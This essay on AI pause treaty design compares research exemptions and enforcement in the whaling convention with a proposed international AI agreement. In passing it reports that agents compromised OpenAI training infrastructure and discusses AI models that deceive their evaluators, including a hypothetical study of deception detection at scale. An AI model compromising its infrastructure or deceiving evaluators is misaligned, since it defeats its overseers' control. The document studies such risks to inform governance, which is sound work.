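Japan said it was "deeply disappointed" but would abide by the decision, as Oxford University Press noted on its blog. The ruling still left Japan free to design another programme. Australia had asked for an order against any future permits that were not for research, but the judges thought this unnecessary because the treaty already forbade such permits. They said only that they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning.

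In September 2014 the International Whaling Commission tried to make that reasoning part of its own reviews. Its *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (2014) acknowledged that the ruling bound only the two parties but called it "a highly authoritative guide" to Article VIII. It told the Scientific Committee to use the Court's factors to assess new proposals. It also asked governments to issue no further permits until the Commission had considered the committee's advice. Members adopted the resolution by 35 votes to 20, with five abstentions.

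In *Countries impose tighter regulation of scientific whaling* (2014), WWF's head of delegation welcomed this as a decision to "close the loophole". But Japan voted against the non-binding resolution and said it would go ahead with a new programme anyway, according to WWF's *Whaling commission shifts toward conservation agenda* (2014). The Commission was not due to meet again until 2016, so a government that complied would have had to wait two years.

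Japan had clearly studied the judgment when it published its new plan, NEWREP-A, that November. The plan targeted only minke whales, at 333 a year. It had a fixed term of twelve years, a review halfway through and trials of non-lethal methods. The researchers based the sample size on the age at sexual maturity, the one item for which the Court had found some explanation in the old plan.

A panel of independent experts examined the proposal early in 2015 and concluded that Japan had not shown it needed to kill whales to meet its aims. Japan supplied further analysis, and in June the Scientific Committee could not agree on whether it was enough. The fleet sailed in December. In 2017 an expert panel raised a similar objection to Japan's new programme in the North Pacific, and Japan went ahead with that programme too.

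The ruling cut the Antarctic target for minke whales by about 60%, ended the plans to kill fin whales and humpbacks there, and made Japan give fuller reasons for its numbers. It reduced the actual hunt much less. The new target of 333 was about a quarter below JARPA II's average catch, but well above the 170 whales the fleet killed in 2010/11 and the 103 in 2012/13. The ruling also came only after Japan's whalers had completed nine seasons under JARPA II.

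On 6 October 2015, two months before the fleet sailed, Japan replaced its declaration accepting the Court's authority with one that excludes disputes over research on living marine resources and over their conservation, management or exploitation. This prevented Australia or any other country from bringing another whaling case against Japan there without Japan's agreement, and no court ever ruled on whether the 333 whales a year were for research.

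## Research exemptions in an AI pause

The Court could assess how much of Japan's whaling was for research because killing a whale and studying one are different activities. But the activity that an AI pause restricts is itself research. A company that trains a larger model to sell and a laboratory that trains one to study its safety use the same chips and much the same code, and produce the same kind of model.

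The results of safety research and capabilities research can be hard to tell apart. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly as safety research. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. A panel reviewing the proposal in 2017 would have had good reason to approve it as safety work.

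Answering some safety questions may also require the strongest models. A small model may be unable to deceive the people testing it, so a method for catching deception could work on small models but fail on large ones.

### Should safety research be exempt?

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, doubts that states could keep up a halt for decades. He argues that too many actors could build dangerous AI, a new government might pull its country out, and limits on algorithmic research are hard to verify. So he thinks people should use the time a pause gives them, and that the pause should above all leave room for alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) on real AI systems. That includes research done by AI, because he thinks human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow".

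He also estimates the harm from a delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this is quite achievable, at least for some years. Even the lower figure would probably be hard to achieve if the pause also stopped safety research.

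Scher and colleagues are much more doubtful about having AI do the alignment research. The first systems able to attempt it may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to create. Either kind might be misaligned, and people would find it hard to be confident that it was not.

Safety research could also make AI more capable by accident. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold on its own. If an exempt laboratory discovered a similar idea and it leaked, the pause would become weaker everywhere, and inspectors could not reverse the leak.

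Some people therefore want alignment research on current kinds of AI to stop as well. As Carlsmith describes this view, humanity should either give up on advanced AI or first find ways to enhance human abilities. He replies that even enhanced researchers would eventually have to work on real AI systems, which would raise the same question.

OpenAI has already tried a brief pause with something like a safety exemption. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July after agents had compromised it, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Between 20 July and 6 August, it still ran reinforcement learning experiments on models of its most advanced class, Astra. Most of the computing in those experiments went to testing safety and security improvements, and the rest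 went to other purposes. OpenAI could hardly check its new safeguards without running some training under them, but it also decided for itself which experiments to run.

Another proposal, from 2023, would exempt only one project, a Multinational AGI Consortium. Governments would run this secure laboratory together and forbid training above a limit everywhere else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work.) One shared site should be easier to monitor than several national ones, and no member would gain a lead over the others.

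Opponents reply that the limit exists because nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and shared ownership doesn't change that. They argue that governments will want to cross the limit for their own important projects if it is low enough that doing so is clearly safe, and that if crossing it might be dangerous, that risk remains when the consortium crosses it. Opponents also think the public would accept a limit without exceptions more readily than one that a chosen group may cross.

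This argument is strong if the danger comes mainly from the system itself, but weaker if much of the danger comes from haste and poor security, because a careful joint project could then be safer than a rushed national one. Carlsmith separately worries that arrangements that leave room for safety research and later approvals tend to concentrate power over AI. The MIRI draft does not create a joint project, but Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored one among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

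Both sides could accept much safety research that involves no large training runs. Researchers could keep studying large models trained before the pause. An exemption for a new large run therefore requires a reason why the research cannot be done on existing models.

### The exemptions in the MIRI draft

Under Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft, the Technical Body may authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow a training run above the Strict Threshold under the Technical Body's oversight. It can also create a presumption of approval for runs between the Monitored and Strict Thresholds.

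Article VIII covers research, whatever the size of the training run. It restricts work on four subjects: better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, the manufacture of AI chips, and the design of better ones. The draft sorts research like this:

- **Permitted:** Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, needs no permission as long as it does not advance general capabilities.
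- **Controlled:** Researchers may work on a restricted subject, but their government must monitor the work and open it to the Technical Body for review.
- **Banned:** Nobody may do the research, and member states may not fund, teach, publish or host it.

A division of the Technical Body, with a representative from each member state, decides which restricted subjects are controlled and which are banned. It can move the boundaries later, though the Executive Council can veto changes.

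Neither article mentions alignment research by name. "Safety evaluations" suggests testing a model, which is narrower than training a new one to be safer. Alignment work that doesn't affect general capabilities is unrestricted, but a method like reinforcement learning from human feedback could easily count as a better way to train general-purpose AI. Runs above the Monitored Threshold are also limited to techniques on a list that the Technical Body keeps. A laboratory with a new alignment method might therefore need a carve-out for the run, a favourable classification for the research and a place on the list for the method. These requirements would make it hard to pass off capability work as safety research, but they would also slow real safety research.

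*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has nearly the same exemption but a different way of granting it. The table compares both versions with whaling permits.

| | Whaling special permit | MIRI draft, Article IV(4) | If Anyone Builds It draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The whalers' own government | The Technical Body, unless an Executive Council member vetoes it | Two-thirds of a 15-member council |
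| Maximum size | None | None | None |
| Who may profit | Anyone the government allows | No rule | No rule |
| Expiry | None required | None required | None required |

The main improvement on the whaling treaty is that a government cannot exempt its own developers. Japan could set its own target of 850 minke whales, whereas an American laboratory that wanted a larger training run would need permission from the Technical Body and no objection from China. On a literal reading, the run would also need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, like any other monitored run.

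The two founders, the United States and China, might still approve each other's carve-outs too readily in return for their own, since both have companies that want to train larger models. The *If Anyone Builds It* version makes this harder because ten of the fifteen council members would have to vote for a carve-out. But it also removes the founders' vetoes, so even if both thought a training run too dangerous, they would need four other members to help them stop it.

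In the other three rows, the AI drafts are as open-ended as Article VIII of the Whaling Convention. The Technical Body could attach a size limit, an expiry date and a ban on sales to each carve-out, but the clause doesn't require it to. Writing these conditions into the treaty itself would be safer, because the Technical Body will face the most pressure to leave them out when an applicant is powerful.

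### Exemptions in existing AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

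The research exclusions make sense in a law that mainly regulates products. The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes a model is in that group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. But its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that trained a very large model and used it only for its own research could at least argue that those duties did not apply.

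The Council of Europe's AI convention similarly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence.

Neither exclusion would work in an AI pause. Developers train every frontier model before they release it, so an exemption for research before release would cover nearly all the training a pause is meant to stop. Negotiators may still face requests for one, because officials often begin with wording their governments have accepted before, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024.

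The AI Act exempts military systems only if they are used exclusively for military purposes. If a government later uses one for civilian purposes, the Act applies to it. A pause could treat safety research the same way, so that a model would lose its exemption as soon as anyone used it for something else.

### Fixed caps and yearly approvals

An exemption that depends only on purpose requires somebody to judge what the applicant really intends. Two older treaties rely less on that judgement.

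The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets states make the most dangerous warfare agents for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical attack. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these agents in total and acquire no more than one tonne a year. It must make most of them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it. The state chooses and approves the facility itself, much as a whaling government issues its own permits, but the treaty caps the quantity.

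The cap works because a tonne is very little compared with a military stockpile. The convention's members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in total. A state that abused its exemption would still be far from having a military stockpile.

Suppose an AI pause gave each state 10^25 FLOP a year for exempt research. A state could spend all of it on one run at ten times the Strict Threshold, so the treaty would also need a limit on each run, comparable to the limit on reaction vessels. Even then, the cap would restrict only training. Unlike nerve agent, a trained model can be copied, so the state could put it in any number of data centres.

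The same cap would also allow more capable models over time, whereas a tonne of sarin is no deadlier now than in 1993. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, the limit on each run would have to fall at the same rate to hold capability constant. The pause's research restrictions should slow that trend, but nobody knows by how much.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals uses exemptions that expire. After the phase-out date, a state that still wants to produce a banned chemical must apply for an "essential use" exemption. It must show that the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, that no feasible alternative exists, and that existing stocks won't suffice. An expert panel reviews the application, and the protocol's member states decide how much to allow for each year. For chlorofluorocarbons,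 the main use they approved was asthma inhalers.

The Protocol exempts laboratory work separately. Suppliers must sell the chemicals for it at high purity and in small containers, such as cylinders of less than three litres. A factory would find it very awkward to buy tonnes of refrigerant this way, so nobody has to investigate each buyer's motives.

Exemptions can be large even when they need approval every year. The Montreal Protocol allows yearly exemptions for "critical uses" of methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers pump into soil. In 2005, the first year of the ban in developed countries, the members allowed the United States more than a third of what it had used in 1991. But American growers had to justify the exemption again each year while alternatives improved. By 2016, the last year for which the United States applied, the allowance had fallen to about 1% of the 1991 amount.

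An AI pause could use the same test for alternatives and automatic expiry. Most alignment projects would easily pass a test of whether their subject matters for safety, so the decision would depend on whether researchers could learn the same thing another way. The main difficulty is that a single mistaken approval could do lasting harm. The Protocol's members could correct a generous allowance the next year, but states could not undo the training of a dangerous model if somebody had already copied it. The yearly approvals would therefore also need a limit on each training run.

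### A request for a large alignment run

Suppose a state asks the Technical Body to let one of the state's laboratories train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the Strict Threshold. The laboratory has a method for detecting when a model deceives its evaluators and wants to know whether it still works on larger models. It plans to train five models of increasing size, from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and measure how often the method succeeds on each. A company will pay part of the cost and sell access to the largest model afterwards.

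The Technical Body could apply the questions that the Court asked about JARPA II, with FLOP in place of whales and frontier-scale training in place of killing. The plan would easily qualify as scientific research, as JARPA II did, because the laboratory would collect and analyse data systematically. Almost any frontier developer could write a plan that passed this step. The Technical Body would then have to decide whether the plan's design is reasonable in relation to its aim.

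The Court looked for evidence that Japan had considered non-lethal methods. For AI research, the closest equivalent to those methods is work on existing models. The laboratory could test its method on models that developers had trained with more than 10^25 FLOP before the pause. It could also use post-training, within the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP, to deliberately make one of them deceptive and see whether the method detects it. The laboratory might object that existing models differ in their data and training methods as well as their size, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size. That objection is fair, but the laboratory should have run these tests first and be able to report which questions they left unanswered.

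The study may not need so much computation. If the success rate changes by the same amount with every tenfold increase in model size, and chance variation is equally large at every size, the precision of the estimated change depends on how widely the model sizes are spread. The spread is the sum of each model's squared distance from the average size, with distance counted in tenfold steps. A higher total means a more precise estimate.

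| Design | Total training | Largest run | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model at each of five sizes, 10^22 to 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10 |
| One model at each of three sizes, 10^22 to 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 2 |
| Five models at each of three sizes, 10^22 to 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10 |

Fifteen smaller models would give the same precision as the proposed five, with a twentieth of the computation and no run above the Strict Threshold. The laboratory therefore can't justify the large run by saying it needs the precision.

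The laboratory could justify the run by arguing that the steady pattern may break above 10^24 FLOP, for instance because models only become good at deception beyond that scale. This argument is better than any that Japan offered for its sample of 850 minke whales, because tests on smaller models really would miss such a break. But it doesn't explain the choice of 10^26 FLOP, since a run of 10^25 FLOP would use a tenth as much computation and might already show a break. The laboratory should also state beforehand how large a drop in the success rate would count as a break, so that it cannot choose the figure later to suit the run it wanted.

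The Court's remaining factors would lead to these conditions:

- **Time frame:** The permit should expire on a fixed date. The Technical Body should also examine the model partway through, which the MIRI draft allows by letting it request copies during training.
- **Planned and actual use:** If the laboratory gets its answer at 10^25 FLOP, the permission for the rest should lapse. Japan never lowered its targets to match its catches.
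- **Results:** The Court counted published papers, but publishing details of a large run could help others train dangerous models. The Technical Body might have to judge the results in private, where outside scientists could not check them.
- **Cooperation:** Scientists from rival states could join the project and confirm that it is what the applicant says. The applicant would have to accept that they might learn its training methods.

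Commercial use of the model needs a stricter rule than the one the Court applied to whale meat. Japan could sell the meat as long as the research alone justified the number of whales it killed. By that standard, the company could sell access to the model as long as the research alone justified its size. But unlike a whaler, who can sell each whale only once, the company could sell access to the same model to millions of customers, and a larger model will usually earn more. The company would therefore have a strong reason to prefer 10^26 FLOP and to find researchers who could defend the figure. A simpler rule would forbid sales, keep the model at the monitored site and require its deletion when the study ends. The members would then have to pay for the research themselves.

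Under these tests, the Technical Body should refuse the run of 10^26 FLOP. It could approve the fifteen smaller models without a carve-out and invite the laboratory to apply again for a single run of 10^25 FLOP if the results still left a good reason for one. It would also decide before training began, not years afterwards as the Court did.

### When existing models do the research

The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models, some of which can now do AI research. That leaves a larger gap in its restrictions than an exemption for training would.

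In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this was a minor problem because existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. But they warned that this could change if a model became able to automate much of AI development. They wrote that an agreement would then have to control what models do as well as how developers train them, and would need more invasive measures.

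By September 2026 OpenAI had what it called an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, the agents in its research organisation had worked fewer total hours than the people. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

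In November OpenAI said its agents finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

People still choose what to work on and which results to pursue. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in the months before September needed at least one human intervention. So if a training ban began in late 2026, existing models would still need researchers' help to develop superintelligence. But each researcher could do far more work than Scher and colleagues had assumed, including work on the algorithms that make a fixed threshold less strict.

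A laboratory could exploit this without any large training run. It could use an existing model as a team of research agents that devise changes to training methods and test each one in a run just below the Monitored Threshold, for which Article IV requires no approval. About 100 such tests would use as much computation as one run at the Strict Threshold. If the agents found a method that needs a tenth of the usual computation, a run at the Strict Threshold could produce a model that would previously have needed ten times as much.

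Article VIII of the draft would forbid much of this work, whether people or AI agents did it. But the draft's checks on research focus on people, through interviews, employment records and auditors in selected organisations. Some of its checks on chips would also miss work done by agents. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, so that they can run a model but not train one. Agents running on those chips could still read papers, write code and plan experiments.

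The chips for this work would be available, because a training ban would free them. OpenAI saw something similar on a small scale in August, when it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The following week, the computing power used for the affected kind of training on Astra fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. This was one week at one company, but it gives reason to expect that developers under a pause would move idle chips to whatever use remained lawful.

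Drafters could close part of the gap by treating AI research done by AI agents as controlled research and opening records of each task to the Technical Body. Amodei's proposed speed limits against full recursive self-improvement address the same problem, but through national legislation. Exempting agents that do safety research would again require inspectors to judge the purpose of the work, which is difficult because, as OpenAI points out, an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Capping the number of chips that may run research agents would avoid that judgement, but it would slow alignment research along with the agents' other research.

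## Who inspects and who punishes

The whaling treaty relies on whalers' own governments to punish ordinary breaches, such as killing a protected whale. Governments rarely enforce the rules by suing each other in The Hague. Under Article IX, printed in Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), each government must punish breaches by people and ships under its jurisdiction and bring any prosecution itself. It must also send the Commission details of every infraction its inspectors report, along with the penalty. The article forbids paying gunners and crews a bonus for illegally killed whales.

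The Commission receives these reports and may make recommendations. It cannot prosecute a whaler, fine a government or expel a member for breaking the rules. This arrangement can work when a whaler cheats for private gain and the government wants to stop it, but not when the government orders the cheating.

### The Soviet catches

The Soviet government underreported its whale catches to the International Whaling Commission for more than twenty years, beginning in 1948. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham use formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers to estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales, 178,726 of which were not reported to the Commission. In an earlier article, *A Whale of a Deception*, the same two biologists put the unreported number at probably over 200,000.

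| Species and ocean | Whales reported | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |

Two fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. The population collapsed, and whaling stations on both countries' coasts had to close. The fleets reported killing more fin whales than they actually did, for reasons that remain unclear.

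The false figures also led the Commission to make a bad rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet whalers killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but reported mostly males. The Commission concluded that hunting of males should be reduced and cut the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, which steered whalers towards the females they had already depleted. An AI pause could have the same problem. The Technical Body in the MIRI draft would use tests of declared models to decide whether its thresholds were still safe, so false declarations could lead it to set the wrong limits for everyone.

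Soviet planners set each fleet a production target without regard to how many whales were left. Whalers who met it earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary, and the planners often made one year's result the next year's target. Article IX of the whaling convention prohibits bonuses for illegal whales, but the government that paid them was also responsible for enforcing the article.

The fleets carried inspectors, and some of them kept accurate records. Those on the *Dalniy Vostok* recorded that 4,391 of the 6,006 whales killed in 1966, or 73%, were taken against the rules. Two years later the same fleet received two telegrams at once, one with a senior official's objection to the killing of undersized whales and the other with a suggestion that the fleet produce 12,000 tonnes more than the plan required. The inspectors first imposed strict penalties, then received instructions to help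 the fleet meet its target. They answered to the ministry that wanted the whales, so their accurate counts did not stop the violations.

Scientists on Soviet whaling fleets could report illegal catches only to the Soviet authorities. Yuri Mikhalev, a biologist who joined a fleet in 1964, complained with some colleagues, and the authorities stopped his pay for eight months. When he persisted, the fisheries minister said he would end the illegal whaling the next day if the biologists could tell him what would replace it in the Five-Year Plan.

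### Why it took until 1972 to put observers on board

Other governments had good reason to suspect the Soviet Union. It had agreed to take 20% of the Antarctic quota, yet it increased its fleets there from two to four. In 1965 the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough calculated that the reported catches were too small to explain how many humpbacks were dying. He concluded that somebody was killing large numbers illegally, but did not name the country. Three scientists the Commission had asked to assess the Antarctic stocks found the Soviet data so odd that they ignored most of it.

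Nobody formally accused the Soviet Union of cheating. Norwegian companies and officials discussed the cheating among themselves in 1960 but did not raise it in the Commission, because they feared the Soviet Union would leave. The treaty also gave them no procedure for raising it, since each government reported only its own infractions.

Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but the Soviet delegation kept finding reasons to delay them. It first wanted every whaling country to join the treaty, then wanted a new division of the quota, and at one point said its ships would accept observers only from communist countries. A secret Soviet report from the early 1960s explains the resistance. It estimated that 60% of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic broke the rules, and that observers would end those catches. Japan also helped delay the scheme, and the first observers did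 not sail until 1972.

Once observers sailed with the fleets, the large-scale illegal catches stopped, so observers clearly made a difference. But the Soviet and Japanese fleets carried each other's observers. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet illegal whaling*, found that some illegal catches continued, and Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports at least 17 illegally killed blue whales in the scheme's first year. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, Japanese observers knew of some of these catches and went along with them while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Observers from a country that neither hunted whales nor bought the meat would have had less reason to keep quiet.

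The Soviet fraud became public only after the Cold War, when Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who advised Russia's president, described it to a conference of 1,500 scientists. *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, Berzin's memoir, presents this as a national confession. The fleets had kept a second, secret log of their real catches, and scientists later used these logs to correct the record.

### Testing the meat

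Genetic testing can check catches without relying on anyone aboard the ship. The geneticist Scott Baker and colleagues used it in South Korea, where fishermen may sell whales that die accidentally in their nets. Between 1999 and 2003, they repeatedly bought whale meat in shops and markets and used DNA to tell which pieces came from the same minke whale.

The team then applied a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. The less often a buyer gets meat from the same whale twice, the more whales there must be on the market. The team identified just over 200 whales and estimated that about 827 had passed through the markets, with a standard error of about 160. The government had reported 458, which was probably too low even allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate.

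Testers need only a market where they can buy whale meat, not access to ships or official records. Inspectors under an AI pause could similarly test the models that companies sell and check whether permitted training could have produced them. That would help against a developer that cheated to win customers, but it would not reveal a model that a company or an army kept for its own use.

### Punishment from Washington

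The Commission could not punish anyone, but two American laws let the United States penalise countries by restricting their fish imports and their fishing in American waters. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the secretary of commerce can "certify" that a country's nationals are undermining an international conservation programme, and the president may then ban fish products from that country. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 took away some of this discretion. If the secretary certifies a country for undermining the Commission, the government must cut the amount of fish that country may catch in American waters by at least half.

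Japan's fishing in U.S. waters was worth far more than its whaling. In 1984 Japan was still hunting sperm whales despite a zero quota, to which it had objected. That November it agreed to drop its objection to the Moratorium and end commercial whaling by 1988. In return, the United States promised not to certify Japan as long as it kept to agreed catches until then.

Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required the secretary to certify any country that exceeded a quota. Two lower courts agreed, but in June 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against the groups, five to four, in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society*. It held that Congress had not required certification for every breach, and that the secretary could reasonably accept a firm promise to stop instead. Congress had made the penalty automatic, but officials could still avoid it by declining to make the finding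 that triggered it.

The table lists the main American threats and penalties. The first three entries come from *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*.

| Year | Country | American action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Japan, Soviet Union | Certified both for exceeding a minke quota | Both accepted the next season's quotas |
| 1978 | Chile, Peru, South Korea | Threatened to certify them | All three joined the Commission |
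| 1979 | Spain | Threatened to certify it | Spain observed a quota it had objected to |
| 1984 | Japan | Agreed not to certify it | Japan ended commercial whaling by 1988 |
| 1985 | Soviet Union | Certified it and halved its fishing allocation | Commercial whaling stopped in 1987 |
| 1986 | Norway | Certified it | Norway announced a suspension |
| 1988 | Japan | Certified it and cut a fishing allocation that was already zero | Permit whaling continued |
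| 1993 | Norway | Certified it | Commercial whaling continued |
| 2000 | Japan | Certified it and denied it future fishing rights | Permit whaling continued |
| 2004, 2011, 2014 | Iceland | Certified it each time | Iceland kept its right to hunt and went on whaling |

The United States did use fishing rights as a penalty, but only the Soviet Union had an allocation to lose. No president had banned imports from any country over whaling by the time of Iceland's last certification in 2014. The only import ban under the Pelly Amendment was against Taiwan in 1994, over its trade in tiger and rhinoceros parts.

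The threats seem to have worked well until 1986 and hardly at all from 1988. They were not the only cause of the early successes. Ivashchenko and Clapham also attribute the end of Soviet whaling to the high cost of running the last fleet. The later failures have a fairly clear explanation. The United States had reserved more and more of the fish in its waters for its own boats, and by 1988 Japan had no allocation left to lose. The remaining threat was an import ban, but that would have hurt American buyers too, and governments increasingly challenged such bans under trade law. Sumi also doubted that such unilateral sanctions were legal.

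In the 1984 deal, Japan gave up its objection partly to protect its access to fish in American waters, but it lost that access within four years anyway. A government offered chips or market access in return for joining an AI pause would have reason to ask how long the offer would last.

### Inspection under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China will each expect the other to cheat, so their draft provides for far more inspection than the Whaling Convention does. Article VII requires continuous checks wherever a state keeps more than 16 H100-equivalents together. Inspectors may work on site, use tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator declares what the chips are doing, and the Technical Body can have a declared job rerun to check whether the result matches.

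Under the draft, the chips must be switched off if these methods do not give enough assurance. Whaling fleets, by contrast, kept hunting during the roughly seventeen years when the whaling states could not agree on observers. An operator who holds up inspection would lose the use of the chips, which should make delay much less attractive.

The rules are looser for sensitive sites, such as military or intelligence data centres, where foreign inspectors may get less physical access. Neither founder would be likely to sign without a concession like this, but these sites are also where a government could most easily keep a project secret.

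Article X covers undeclared sites. Any member may request a "challenge inspection", a visit at short notice to a suspected site. If the Executive Council approves, the host country must give access within 24 hours. Both the host and the accuser must accept the inspectors, and no country has to host more than 20 such inspections a year.

The same article entitles whistleblowers to protection from retaliation, a confidential way to report, and asylum for themselves and their families. Mikhalev and his colleagues had none of these. Asylum probably matters most, because a government that runs a secret project is unlikely to protect the person who exposes it.

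### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as the kind of group that could supply them. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

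Bank supervisors have legal authority, so a bank cannot refuse them entry. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably withdraw their access, which is a reason for Amodei's call on governments to make access compulsory. Even then, evaluators would mainly reassure the public and the company's own government. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that they do not tell Beijing whether an American laboratory is complying, or Washington whether a Chinese one is. She thinks perfect verification is impossible and would aim to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly".

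| Inspectors | Who sends them | Who acts on their findings |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling inspectors | The Soviet government | The same government |
| Whaling observers from 1972 | Another whaling country | The whalers' own government |
| Embedded evaluators | An outside group that the company admits | The company, unless a law gives a regulator that power |
| Inspectors in the MIRI draft | The United States, China and the Technical Body | The Executive Council, or states acting alone |

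Embedded evaluators could still be useful in a treaty. They would know a company's normal work well enough to notice a change that a visiting inspector might miss. Other countries would trust their records more if some of the evaluators came from the rival country, as some auditors would under the MIRI draft.

### From a complaint to the use of force

Article XI of the draft gives members a formal way to accuse another government, which Norway lacked in 1960. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can take the complaint to the Executive Council. The Council may order more monitoring, make a violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

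Protective actions under Article XII include cyberattacks on an AI project, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Before acting, a state needs credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Its response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate. A member does not need permission to act, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards.

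Scher and colleagues defend writing this kind of enforcement action into the agreement. They argue that states would take such action anyway if they thought their survival was at stake, and that a clear threat deters better than a vague one. The text can also set limits, such as a ban on annexing territory.

There are several serious objections:

- **Legality:** The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and the Charter overrides other treaties. Members could perhaps consent in advance to action on their own territory, but they cannot consent for anyone else.
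- **Mistakes:** Governments can be wrong about secret programmes. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons that did not exist. A data centre is also harder to judge from outside than a missile site, since the same building can run permitted and forbidden work.
- **Escalation:** A nuclear-armed state whose data centres had just been bombed might not keep its promise not to retaliate.
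- **Misuse:** A state could use the clause as cover for an attack on a rival's economy. The review afterwards is a weak safeguard, because a founder could block a finding against itself.

A broader objection is that enforcement will not work for AI as it has for nuclear weapons. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that inspectors cannot examine a model the way they can examine a centrifuge plant, and that American chip controls led China to build up its own industry. The point about inspection applies more to algorithms than to large training runs, which need buildings full of chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The point about chip controls is harder to answer, because a threat to withhold chips, like the American threat over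 fish, works only while the other country needs the chips.

### When the accused has a veto

Suppose Chinese intelligence finds signs that the United States is training a large model on 10,000 H100s at an undeclared site. China files a complaint. The United States acknowledges it and replies on the fifth day that the site does ordinary military computing. In those five days the chips, running at half speed, could have performed about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the Strict Threshold.

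If China asked for a challenge inspection of the United States, the United States could block it, because the Executive Council can approve one only by consensus and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of cheating. The United States could also block a finding that it had violated the agreement. China could do the same if the United States accused it. Each founder can also veto decisions of the Technical Body, including an order to switch off its own chips. The formal penalties therefore work against every member except the two most able to build superintelligence.

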